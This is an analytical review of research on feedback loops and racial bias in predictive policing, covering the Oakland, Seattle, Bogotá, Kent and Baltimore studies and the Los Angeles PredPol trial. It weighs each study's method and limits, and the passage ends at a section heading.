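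The estimates are similar across Oakland partly because they depend only on who lives in each cell. Two cells with similar residents get similar estimates even if one contains a busy drug market. The method also assumes that age, sex, race and income predict drug use in Oakland as they do nationally. But the estimates would have to be extremely wrong to explain the contrast with the police records. The two clusters have 200 times as many records as elsewhere, so even if drug offences were ten times as common there, police would still have recorded 20 times as large a share of them.

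The comparison does not show why police recorded so much more in the clusters. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum was interested in statistical bias, which can arise even if officers are not prejudiced. For instance, if a force sent extra patrols to West Oakland because of shootings, it would also find more drugs there.

### Adding records where patrols go

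In the run for 2011, the forecasts had no effect on the records, but in a second experiment they did. Whenever the algorithm flagged a cell, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes recorded there by 20%, as if extra patrols had found more crime, and included the added crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rate between flagged cells and all other cells grew larger than in the run without added crimes, so the forecasts concentrated more and more on places that police were already visiting.

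The effect has a limit under this rule. A cell that the algorithm flagged every day would have 1.2 times its usual number of records. The average forecast follows the rate of records, so it would settle about 20% too high for that cell. Most of the records would exist whatever the algorithm predicted, unlike in the urn model with only discovered incidents.

Isaac's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, describes the rule differently, as a 20% chance each day that police discover additional crime in a flagged cell. If they found one extra crime each time, a cell flagged every day would gain about 73 records a year, however little crime police had recorded there before. In most cells, that would be a much larger increase than under the other rule. Both rules push the forecasts in the same direction, but the 20% is an assumption in both. Nobody measured how many more drug crimes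 Oakland officers found when they patrolled a cell more often.

### The dispute over the study

PredPol objected that its product does not forecast drug crime. The researchers replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the non-profit where they did the work. They said they had picked drug crime because they could compare police records of it with a survey, and that they expected any reasonable model trained on the same records to give very similar forecasts. They also said that a forecasting contest run by the US National Institute of Justice included drug crime. Isaac later cited an email, obtained by journalists, in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the crimes the company predicted included "drug crime".

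The reply supports the general argument well, because the algorithm cannot correct unrepresentative records of any type of crime. The email is weaker evidence, since it shows what a lobbyist offered, not what any force used. Neither shows that the Oakland numbers apply to burglary or car theft, which police learn of mainly from victims. The twofold difference between Black and white residents was found for drug crime in one city, using the published algorithm. The Markup notes that the study did not involve any predictions PredPol had issued.

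HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) states that its comparison assumes drug users commit drug crimes where they live. Critics also objected that many people buy or use drugs elsewhere. The researchers replied that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not selling. For the claim about indoor use, they cited two rather narrow studies, one of cannabis smoking and one of young women who start using heroin.

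This reply is reasonable as a claim about where people use drugs, since counting some users on a nearby street instead of at home would not remove a 200-fold difference. But about a third of the incidents were not for possession, and a map of users' homes is a poor guide to where people sell drugs. The estimate also counts users, not the offences that police record, and one person can commit many offences. West Oakland and Fruitvale may therefore have had more drug offences than other areas, even if the true difference was much smaller than the one in police records.

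The researchers correctly added that their second experiment does not need the estimate of drug use. If police find extra crime wherever they are sent, and those crimes go into the data, the records become less representative even if they were perfect to begin with. How much less representative they become depends on the assumed 20% increase in recorded crime.

Critics also said that the study had used arrests, whereas PredPol trains on crime reports. The researchers clarified that their data contained all drug incidents in the Oakland police's crime reports, whether or not an arrest followed, and that they had written "arrests" to keep a short magazine article simple. The 200-fold difference is therefore best read as a difference in recorded drug incidents.

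They also argued that crime reports would be free of the problem only if police knew about crimes equally well everywhere but made arrests only in poor and minority areas. This is persuasive for drug crime but goes too far for crime in general, since the error in burglary reports may be smaller or run in the opposite direction.

### Drug arrests in Seattle

Researchers in Seattle avoided some of these difficulties by watching drug sales as well as counting users. For *Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race*, Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues (2005) collected police reports of drug possession arrests from January 1999 to April 2001. They compared the people arrested with people in publicly funded drug treatment and people who exchanged needles at five sites in the city. They left out patients whom a court had sent to treatment, who would have carried any bias in arrests into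 the comparison.

| Drug | Possession arrests | Black share of people arrested | Black share of people in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack cocaine | 3,058 | 63.1% | 47.4% |
| Marijuana | 1,088 | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| Heroin | 638 | 13.5% | 21.6% |
| Methamphetamine | 239 | 9.6% | 5.4% |

Black people made up 8.4% of Seattle's population. Their share of arrests was higher than their share of treatment patients for crack, marijuana and methamphetamine, but lower for heroin. Neither of the two comparison groups, public treatment patients and needle exchange clients, is a random sample of drug users. Public treatment misses people who pay for private care, who are more often white, and needle exchanges miss most people who smoke crack. Beckett and colleagues therefore counted a difference as solid only if it appeared in both comparisons. The higher arrest shares for crack, marijuana and methamphetamine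 did.

The choice of drug mattered more than the differences within each row. Crack accounted for most possession arrests, and only 22.1% of people arrested for any other drug were Black. The researchers estimated the number of purchases to check whether crack was simply the drug that people most often bought in public. They applied the national rate of crack use to Seattle's population aged 12 and over, which gave 568 users, and multiplied by 1.5 because arrested people in Seattle reported buying crack more often than those elsewhere. The resulting 852 users bought crack an average of 15 times a month, for a total of 12,780 purchases. Of these users, 63.2% had made their last purchase outdoors, which implied about 8,077 outdoor purchases a month.

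By the same calculation, crack made up a third of outdoor purchases of crack, heroin, powder cocaine and methamphetamine, but 75.2% of possession arrests for the four drugs. Judging by records of seized weapons, violence did not explain the police's focus on crack either. Officers found guns in 2.3% of crack arrests and 25.9% of heroin arrests. In some undercover operations, officers turned down heroin and powder cocaine and asked for crack.

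These calculations also show a weakness in the kind of survey the Oakland study used. Even after an upward adjustment, the household survey gave an estimate of only 649 heroin users in Seattle. Local health officials estimated that 10,000 to 14,000 people injected heroin in the surrounding county, most of them in Seattle. Household surveys tend to miss people without a stable home, and many respondents conceal their drug use. In one study of people under arrest, about half of those who tested positive for crack or opiates had denied using them. In Seattle, the undercount of heroin users strengthens the finding about crack, because more heroin purchases would reduce crack's share of the total. In Oakland, a similar undercount could hide a concentration of heavy users in particular neighbourhoods.

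The observers spent 100 hours in two outdoor drug markets in April 2002. In Capitol Hill, a mostly white area, 3% of the buyers they saw were Black, compared with 20.5% of the people police arrested there for possession. Downtown, the figures were 38.5% and 45.8%. Since the observers recorded sales where they happened, the objection about home addresses does not apply. They saw hundreds of sales in Capitol Hill, where a police captain had said outdoor drug dealing did not occur. But they watched only two places, a year after the period the arrest data cover.

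Arrests for selling drugs showed a similar pattern. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) found that 64% of people arrested for selling drugs in Seattle were Black. *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett) found that the share was 67% for serious drugs in 2005 and 2006, although most sellers were white.

Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement* using a different benchmark. They compared arrests between 2004 and 2007 with the suspects described in drug-related calls to police. Callers described a Black suspect in 64.5% of the usable calls, while 53.3% of the people arrested were Black. By this measure, police arrested fewer Black people than expected. Areas with more calls also tended to have more arrests, so the researchers argued that police had gone where residents asked for them.

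Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Calls show where the public wants officers and whom callers notice, but they do not count drug offences, most of which no caller sees. Beckett also objected that Seattle police had encouraged residents at public meetings to phone in drug activity, so the number of calls partly depended on the police. For a model that forecasts offending, a comparison with drug users is more relevant than a comparison with calls. But even the calls suggest that one area, downtown, was over-policed, since it accounted for 4.5% of the city's drug calls and 11.4% of its drug arrests.

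In New York, the effect of a policy change is visible in the arrest records even without a survey. Police there began to pursue minor offences more aggressively in the 1990s. According to research that Isaac reviews, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and moved from transit stations and tourist areas towards public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Marijuana use is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold in nine years. A model trained on the 2003 arrests would have forecast drug crime in different places from one trained on the 1994 arrests.

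### Arrest as a measure of violent crime

Researchers have often trusted arrest data more for violence than for drugs, because officers have less freedom to ignore a violent crime and because the racial make-up of those arrested roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. They calculated the share of incidents that led to an arrest for Black offenders and for white offenders.

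Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault, at 62% and 44%, and robbery, at 36% and 19%. It was small for rape and murder. A model trained on arrests for assault or robbery would therefore, on average, understate offending by Black people relative to white people. Arrests for drug possession in Seattle instead overstated offending by Black people relative to white people.

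Much of the gap came from differences between cities. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In Nashville, where 57% were Black, they made an arrest in 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. If each city had 1,000 simple assaults, police would make about 260 arrests in Memphis and 540 in Nashville, and a model trained on arrests would rate Nashville about twice as violent.

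Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data contain no record of either. Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had somewhat more officers per resident but arrested a smaller share of offenders. An area with many police can therefore still have few of its assaults solved, and arrest data would then make it look safer than it is.

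The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with a statistical model that accounted for weapons, injuries and other details of each crime. The estimate changed size and even direction depending on which incidents they included, so they warn against reading it as the effect of race. Their figures also cover only incidents known to police, so unreported assaults are missing. The figures show that arrest is a distorted measure of recorded violence, but not how far recorded violence differs from all violence.

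*Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) accounts for unreported crime by dividing arrests by estimates of offences from national surveys. Per estimated offence, police arrested Black men over 30 for drugs and drink-driving about 2.5 times as often as white men of the same age. The estimates for these offences come from the same health survey that Lum and Isaac used, so they share its weaknesses.

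They then examined risk scores, which courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Among people with the same low score, Black people were estimated to have committed fewer crimes than white people. At high scores, the result depended on an assumption about how closely a person's arrests track their unrecorded crimes. These scores rate people rather than places, but the low-score result shows the same kind of error as in Oakland.

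The errors in arrest rates matter for any system that uses arrests to measure crime. They would not pass directly into PredPol's forecasts, which used crime reports. An analyst cannot fix an arrest-based system by assuming that Black neighbourhoods are always over-represented, because the evidence on assault and robbery suggests the opposite.

### Who reports crime to the police

Reporting rates in the national victim survey differ clearly by type of crime and place, but researchers disagree about whether Black victims report more or less often than white victims. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that police generally hear of a larger share of crimes against Black victims, although those victims may cooperate less afterwards. According to Isaac, an analysis of the US survey from 1973 to 2005 found that non-white victims were much less likely to report. He also cites British research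 in which unemployed people, people on low incomes and most non-white groups reported less often.

The disagreement matters for forecasts because it concerns whether police records make a mostly Black neighbourhood look more violent or safer than another with the same number of assaults. National averages cannot show which is true in a particular city.

The number of officers can also affect reporting. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which the economist Steven Levitt found that 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household theft. The effect is small, and the study compares cities, not neighbourhoods. But it means that even records that begin with a victim's call are not fully independent of policing.

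### How precisely surveys can locate crime

Comparing police records with a survey can reveal a large distortion even when the survey is rough. In Oakland, even if the survey estimate had been wrong by a factor of ten, there would still have been a large difference in how much drug crime police recorded. Drawing a correct map is much harder because neighbouring cells may differ by only a few offences a year, and a survey has to be precise enough to detect that.

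Suppose victims of violence report 40% of crimes in one neighbourhood and 50% in another. By the usual statistical standards, a survey would need about 385 victims in each neighbourhood to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If one resident in 50 is a victim in a given year, this means interviewing more than 19,000 people per neighbourhood, and many neighbourhoods have fewer residents than that. Researchers can pool several years of data, but reporting and crime may change in the meantime. Bogotá's victim survey has results for each district, which has made the city a useful setting for simulations, but a district is still much larger than a patrol cell.

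Researchers can also fill the gaps with a statistical model, as Lum and Isaac did with the synthetic population. The map then depends on the model's assumptions wherever the survey has few respondents. If a model uses only age, sex, race and income, it cannot identify a street where crime is high for some other reason, such as a bar or an abandoned building. Police records might show the high crime there, so replacing them with the model's estimates could make a forecast worse in some places and better in others.

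Many offences have no survey data to compare with police records. The US victim survey leaves out crimes against businesses, such as shoplifting, and crimes without a direct victim, such as carrying an illegal gun. The health survey covers drug use but is little help in locating drug sales.

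## Simulations of crime forecasting in Bogotá, Kent and Baltimore

In a simulation, researchers invent the offences, or take them from a real list, and decide which ones enter the police records. They can then compare a model's forecasts with every offence, recorded or not. Researchers cannot make this comparison with surveys, which cannot measure the number of offences in a single patrol cell, or with field trials such as the one in Los Angeles, which miss offences that nobody recorded. However, simulations also require researchers to decide how often victims report crime and how much officers find on patrol, and those choices largely determine the results.

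### Victim reports in Bogotá

Developers of forecasting software objected to the Oakland simulation because it used drug crime, whereas their products learn mostly from crimes that victims report. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether training on victims' reports solves the problem. Every crime record in its simulated city comes from a victim's report.

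The researchers used Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and has published results for each of the 19 urban districts. Across the districts in the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

The researchers used a self-exciting model like PredPol's to generate a large set of possible crimes covering six years. They then deleted crimes at random in each district until roughly the number expected from its population and victimisation rate remained, and treated these as the true crimes. To create the police records, they kept each true crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. They also shrank the population to a fortieth of its real size to save computing time.

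The researchers trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes, using about four years of data. On each of the next 189 days, both models marked the 50 map cells with the highest predicted rates as hotspots. Each cell was one kilometre square, and 50 cells covered 5.7% of the city. They repeated the procedure 50 times. Because the crimes came from the same kind of model that made the forecasts, any remaining error had to come mainly from reporting.

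The model trained on all crimes marked about the right number of hotspots in every district. In Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, the model trained on reported crimes marked on average only 20.4% of the hotspots it should have. In Kennedy, where more victims reported crimes, it marked 126.1%, or about 3.3 hotspots too many.

The table shows how this happened in four districts. Reported crimes per 100 residents are the product of the two survey rates. The last column gives the lowest true crime rate, in simulated crimes per cell per day, at which the model trained on reports marked a cell as a hotspot.

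| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reported crimes per 100 residents | Lowest true rate in a hotspot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6 | 0.27 |

Usaquén ranks first of the 19 districts by crimes per resident but fourteenth by reported crimes per resident. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hotspot. Multiplying each district's cut-off by its reporting rate gives between 0.08 and 0.11 reported crimes a day in all four districts compared. The model therefore used nearly the same cut-off for reported crimes in each, so cells needed more crime to become hotspots in districts where a smaller share of crimes was reported.

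Akpinar and colleagues repeated the test with a moving average, which forecasts each cell's crime from its own recent counts, and found similar distortions, so the self-exciting formula was not the cause.

### Correcting for reporting rates

Akpinar and colleagues then divided each cell's forecast by the reporting rate of its district. If 20% of victims in a district report crimes, this multiplies every forecast there by five. The number of hotspots in each district generally moved closer to the correct number, but the model often chose the wrong cells. In Usaquén, its cut-off for marking a cell as a hotspot was lower than that of the model trained on all crimes. In Engativá, the correction moved the cut-off further from the correct value.

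This happens because the number of reported crimes varies by chance. Suppose 20 crimes happen in a cell in Usaquén. Victims report 2.6 of them on average, but the actual number will often be anywhere from one to four. The correction multiplies the number of reports by about 7.7, so the estimate could easily be 8 crimes or 31. Two cells with the same amount of crime can therefore rank far apart.

The researchers concluded that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, and therefore hundreds of separate surveys. Even that might not be enough, because in their simulation each district's rate was already correct for all its cells, since every crime in a district had the same chance of being reported. The remaining errors came from having few reports per cell. In a real city, reporting would also vary within districts, which would add a further error.

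Another approach is to estimate the rates of crime and under-reporting together from daily records. *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events* (Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem, and its method could identify both rates in simulations.

### Where residents distrust the police

The Bogotá result implies that a model trained on victims' reports will underestimate crime in places where people avoid the police. The simulation used reporting rates but not the reasons for them, so it does not show that distrust caused the errors. But research that Akpinar and colleagues review suggests that distrust can reduce reporting. After news of police violence against an unarmed Black man in Milwaukee, residents became far less likely to report crimes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods. Another study found that people whom police had approached were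 less likely to report later crimes, and the effect was stronger for Black and poorer people.

Where heavy patrols have created distrust, a police force that forecast both drug crime and burglary might therefore send too many officers to search residents for drugs and too few to protect their homes.

Low reporting does not always go with poverty, however. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had a low reporting rate, and the researchers suggest this may be because burglary and theft make up more of its crime. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average rate, at 17%. The districts with too many predicted hotspots included middle-class Antonio Nariño as well as working-class Kennedy. In one American study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, a higher share than for any other racial pairing. A forecaster who assumed low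 reporting in every Black or poor district would often be wrong.

### Crimes that officers record wrongly

Police can also distort records of crimes they know about. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Brantingham, an anthropologist and a co-founder of PredPol, examined how this would affect a forecast.

Brantingham argued that the effect of an officer's prejudice depends on whether the officer is dealing with a victim or a suspect. With a burglary victim, the officer may play down the crime by recording it as vandalism or discouraging a report. With a suspect, the officer may record a more serious offence than the one that took place. Playing down crimes lowers the forecast, and exaggerating them raises it. He expected playing down to be more common, since police learn of most crimes from the public.

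To see how much such errors matter, he generated a sequence of 620 crimes at one location from known values of μ, θ and ω. He deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random, as if officers had recorded them as other offences, and refitted the model. He did this five times for each percentage. In a second set of runs, he added crimes instead.

The estimated base rate, μ, fell in proportion to the crimes he deleted. But with fewer than 20% missing, nearly all the average estimates stayed within the range he had found across five sequences with no deletions. Additions had a noticeable effect at lower percentages, and he was more concerned when they exceeded 5%.

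These thresholds are less reassuring than they appear because they come from comparing a consistent error with chance variation, and only the chance variation shrinks as a police force collects more data. The test also covered only one location, so it could not show whether a district would drop off the patrol list if a fifth of its records were missing. The Bogotá survey implies much larger losses, since between 67% and 87% of crimes were never reported to the police.

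Brantingham acknowledged that random errors are unrealistic and that the results might differ if officers tended to misrecord crimes in clusters. He also pointed out that such errors matter mainly for places close to the cut-off for patrols, and that normal changes in crime also move these places on and off the patrol list.

### Random crime and the Kent test

In the Bogotá simulation and in Brantingham's test, patrols did not affect the records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues included this effect in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (2022). They asked whether PredPol's method would create hotspots in a city that had none, and suspected it would because its formula assumes that one crime leads to others nearby.

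The simulated map had 1,600 equal cells, and each crime was equally likely to happen in any of them. Police normally recorded about 30% of crimes. The program raised this rate in cells with higher forecasts, as if more officers were there to find crime. Each day's new records then went into the model, which produced the next day's forecasts.

After 48 days, the cells had split into two groups, one with much more recorded crime than the other, although crime itself was still random and even across the map. The split was visible by the tenth day. In another version, the researchers gave 32 cells an extra 2% of all crimes at the start, which roughly doubled the number in those cells, and then spread later crimes at random. The model quickly reinforced the initial difference.

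The split into two groups depended on how much patrols added to the crime records. It did not occur when police recorded a larger share of crime everywhere and patrols added little.

The researchers also tried more realistic data from Hackney, a London borough that they describe as an urban region of Kent. Each cell had so few crimes that the model's estimates did not settle, and reducing the number of crimes in the random data caused the same problem. This run therefore gives no clear answer about feedback loops. Chapman and colleagues took it as a sign that the model does not work as advertised in places unlike those it came from. That conclusion seems too strong, since Mohler and colleagues had tested the model in Kent itself, where it forecast recorded crime better than a professional analyst.

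Finally, the researchers ran PredPol's method on random crime without letting patrols influence the records. The model correctly treated nearly all the crime as background events, and no false hotspots formed.

### PredPol and ordinary hotspot maps in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting software with maps of past crime, which a police force would probably go back to if it gave up the software. The study used crime records from Baltimore, a highly segregated city whose police began using predictive tools around 2018.

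They tested PredPol's published formula against two hotspot maps made by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each past crime and adds the bumps together. One map used crimes from the past month, and the other used about a year of crimes, as PredPol did.

The simulation began on 1 January 2019 with the full police records from before that date. Each day, the chosen method used the crimes known so far to assign officers to neighbourhoods. The program then took the crimes that Baltimore police had really recorded on that date and decided at random which of them the simulated officers detected. With *k* officers in a neighbourhood, the probability of detecting a crime there was

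$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1 - 0.5)^k$$

A single officer therefore had a 50% chance of detecting a crime, two had a 75% chance and five had a 97% chance. In some settings, victims also had a 40% chance of reporting each crime. The program added the detected and reported crimes to the history, left out the rest and moved on to the next day.

Semsar and colleagues ran each method for 300 days in eight settings, which covered every combination of 40 or 400 officers, a reporting probability of 0 or 0.4, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They repeated each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

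They defined accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. They used two measures of racial fairness. The first was the difference in the average share of officers between mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods. The second compared these neighbourhoods after dividing each one's share of officers by its share of crime. They also measured how unevenly officers were spread across all neighbourhoods, regardless of racial make-up.

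On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in five settings when the comparison used shares of officers, and in six when the comparison accounted for crime. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gap, and the one-month map always spread officers most unevenly across neighbourhoods.

The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each measure got worse over the 300 days.

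| Change over 300 days | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers spread less evenly | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap grew, relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Racial gap grew, share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy fell | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The unevenness of patrols and the racial gap relative to crime usually grew fastest under PredPol, while the racial gap in the share of officers usually grew fastest under the one-month map. PredPol was the most accurate method in four settings on the first day, but the one-year map was the most accurate in six on the last day. The researchers suggest that the one-year map might overtake PredPol in a longer simulation. They did not run one because the city's crime pattern would also change over time, and they could not have separated the effect of that change from the effect of the feedback loop.

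Some racial gaps shrank because officers had started out concentrated in neighbourhoods of one racial group and were shifting towards the other. Once the two groups were equal, the gap could open up again in the opposite direction, so the researchers do not treat the shrinking as evidence that the loop had corrected itself.

PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight settings, but all eight used the same city and the same 300 days, and the 20 repetitions varied only the simulated chance events. The study therefore cannot show whether PredPol would also have been the most accurate in another city or another year.

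The detection formula also affects the findings. The first officer in a neighbourhood adds 50 percentage points to the chance of detecting a crime, but the second adds only 25, so spreading officers out tends to increase the number of crimes they detect. Semsar and colleagues found that methods with more even patrols were also more accurate, especially with 400 officers, but they found no such link between accuracy and racial fairness. At least part of the link between even patrols and accuracy follows from the formula.

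### Over-policed white neighbourhoods

The researchers counted a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers was larger than its share of crime. When they used only aggravated assaults, nine of the ten neighbourhoods that most often ranked among the most over-policed were mostly Black, with Downtown the exception. When PredPol used all crimes, eight of the top ten were mostly white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. But when the hotspot maps used all crimes, only two of the six neighbourhoods most often over-policed under the one-month map were mostly white, and only one of four under the one-year map.

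Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations. The shift towards white neighbourhoods was in the trend over time and in which places had the most officers relative to crime. The shift also shows that the choice of offences can reverse the racial direction of the error even with the same formula. One likely reason is that "all crimes" included many thefts, which tend to be common in busy commercial districts, but the study did not test this.

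More seriously, the simulation treats the crimes in Baltimore's police records as all the crimes that happened. Suppose a Black and a white neighbourhood each have 1,000 offences, but police have recorded 400 in the first and 200 in the second because they patrolled the first more heavily. In the simulation, the Black neighbourhood would have twice as much crime. A method that sent it twice as many officers would be scored as perfectly fair, while a method that correctly divided the officers equally would be scored as over-policing the white neighbourhood.

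The finding about white neighbourhoods could therefore mean that PredPol really over-policed them, or that it partly offset an error in the original records. It could also understate the over-policing of white neighbourhoods, if residents of Black neighbourhoods reported a smaller share of crimes. The simulation cannot show which explanation is correct. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that the records may come from an already biased system, but such bias would affect every result that compares officers with crime. The results on how evenly each method spread its officers are more reliable because they require only a count of officers.

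The program applied the 40% reporting probability to crimes that police had recorded, so crimes that Baltimore's residents did not report were missing before the simulation began. It also used the same probability in every neighbourhood, which excluded the differences in reporting that caused the errors in Bogotá. The probability was the same for every offence too, although the national victim survey for 2018 estimated that 61% of aggravated assaults were reported. It was therefore too low in the settings that used only aggravated assaults, which gave patrols too much influence on the records.

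### Data, model or number of patrols

The simulations blame different things for the concentration of patrols, partly because each one allows only some of the possible causes.

| Simulation | Source of the crimes | Reporting differs by area | Patrols add records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | Generated to match Bogotá's survey | Yes | No |
| Brantingham | Generated for one location | Not applicable | No |
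| Chapman and colleagues | Mostly generated at random | No | Yes |
| Semsar and colleagues | Baltimore police records | No | Yes |

In Bogotá, two forecasting methods that both average past records, giving more weight to recent ones, made nearly the same errors. This suggests that the errors came from the data, but methods this similar would probably agree anyway. The test shows that switching between these two would not help, but not whether a method that used other information would do better.

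Chapman and colleagues blamed the model for the hotspots, because the crimes were random and the starting records were unbiased. Semsar and colleagues disagreed, saying the simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas, so some areas would get more police even if the model rated all areas the same. They also pointed out that the hotspots disappeared when the researchers changed the records but not the model.

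The objection about ten areas does not match the published description of the simulation, in which the recording rate rises gradually with the forecast across the whole map. This patrol rule can still turn a trivial difference between forecasts into a large difference between records, because it depends on how many standard deviations a cell's forecast is from the average. If forecasts average 10 crimes with a standard deviation of 0.05, a cell with a forecast of 10.1 gets the largest possible increase in recording and a cell with 9.9 gets none.

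The objection about the records is stronger. PredPol's method produced no false hotspots until patrols influenced the data, so the formula alone was not enough to cause them. The researchers also did not test a different model for comparison, so they could not show that the false hotspots came from the assumption that crimes trigger other crimes. The urn model of Ensign and colleagues does not make this assumption, and it still sends every patrol to one area.

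Part of the disagreement is about what "data" means. The starting records in the random city were unbiased, but the records that police added later were not. The loop depends on the model, the patrols and the new records, so blaming only one of them is misleading. The choice of model still affects how quickly the loop develops. In Baltimore, PredPol and the one-year map started from the same records, but patrols became more uneven in all eight settings with PredPol and in only three with the map.

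The remedy depends on what causes the errors. In the random city, a police force could stop the feedback loop by training the model without the crimes that patrols discover. This would not help in the simulated Bogotá, where patrols discovered no crimes and the errors came entirely from differences in reporting.

The number of officers matters because areas without patrols produce fewer records. Baltimore has more than 200 neighbourhoods, so 40 officers must leave most of them unpatrolled. An unpatrolled neighbourhood where nobody reports a crime adds nothing to the history that day. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman (2026) used the same kind of detection formula with records from Baltimore and Chicago and found that the results were most sensitive to the number of officers.

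### Simulators of long-run fairness

A simulation with one set of assumptions cannot show which assumptions matter most. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs a system many times under different assumptions and measures how each one affects long-term fairness. The paper applies the tool to lending, opioid prescriptions and predictive policing.

For policing, they reused the Bogotá study's forecasting model and method of generating crimes, but in their version, the share of crimes police discovered depended on patrols. Police discovered between 80% and 100% of incidents in and around hotspots, and between 20% and 50% elsewhere. The researchers also varied the size of the area around a hotspot where officers would find more crime. They ran 2,304 simulations across the resulting 105 combinations.

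Each district's score was the number of hotspots the model predicted there relative to the correct number, and unfairness was how much these scores differed between districts. Average unfairness rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end, so a check on the first day would have found almost no problem.

The discovery rate outside hotspots explained 69% of the variation in long-run unfairness, and the rate inside them explained only 5%. The researchers suggest that a force might improve fairness by sending some officers outside the hotspots. They also found that officers discovered fewer incidents in total under the fairest arrangements.

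However, the gap between 69% and 5% comes largely from the ranges they chose. The rate outside hotspots varied by a factor of 2.5, and the rate inside them by only 1.25. If unfairness depended only on the ratio between the two rates, these ranges alone would make the outside rate account for about 15 times as much of the variation as the inside rate, which is close to the difference they found. The result therefore fits a simpler explanation, in which the loop depends on how many times more likely police are to record a crime where they patrol than elsewhere. It does not show that finding crime outside hotspots is more important in itself.

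She and her colleagues did not check their simulation against a real police force, because that would have meant running systems they expected to be unfair. They note instead that it agrees with the urn model of Ensign and colleagues. But both assume that police discover much more crime where the forecasts send them, so this agreement does not show that the assumption is realistic.

The assumption is doubtful for many offences. In the Baltimore simulation, one officer detects half of all crimes in a neighbourhood, including burglaries inside homes. Brantingham points out that much crime stays unknown to police because officers are not very good at discovering it themselves. The simulated feedback loops for burglary in Baltimore and *FairSense* are therefore probably much stronger than real ones, and differences in reporting are likely to matter more. A large difference in detection between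 patrolled and unpatrolled areas is far more plausible for drug possession, because nearly every record comes from an officer's search.

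## Field trials and natural experiments on patrols and arrests

In the simulations, researchers assumed how much extra crime officers would find where they patrolled. In field trials, they can count the arrests and crime reports that real officers make. Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, a change that an agency made for its own reasons. Both methods can show what happens in a place when police patrol it because of a forecast, though researchers usually measure the results in police records.

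### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trial of PredPol's algorithm ran from November 2011 to January 2013 in three police divisions: Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest. For each patrol shift, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes of 500 by 500 feet to mark on a map. Officers then received one of the two maps, selected at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same apart from the positions of the boxes, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds.

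Officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls and chose what to do there. Mohler and colleagues discarded days when the analyst was absent, which left 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's. Because the map was chosen at random, the same officers worked in the same divisions under both maps, and differences in their habits should roughly cancel out.

Both maps predicted where burglary, car theft and theft from cars would occur. The algorithm used only past reports of these crimes. The analysts could use any information they liked, but they mostly studied maps of the past week's crimes and placed boxes on small clusters of them.

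The trial was mainly meant to compare how the algorithm and the analysts affected crime. With an average amount of patrolling, recorded crime fell by 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days. Only the 7.4% drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did.

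### Arrests under the two maps

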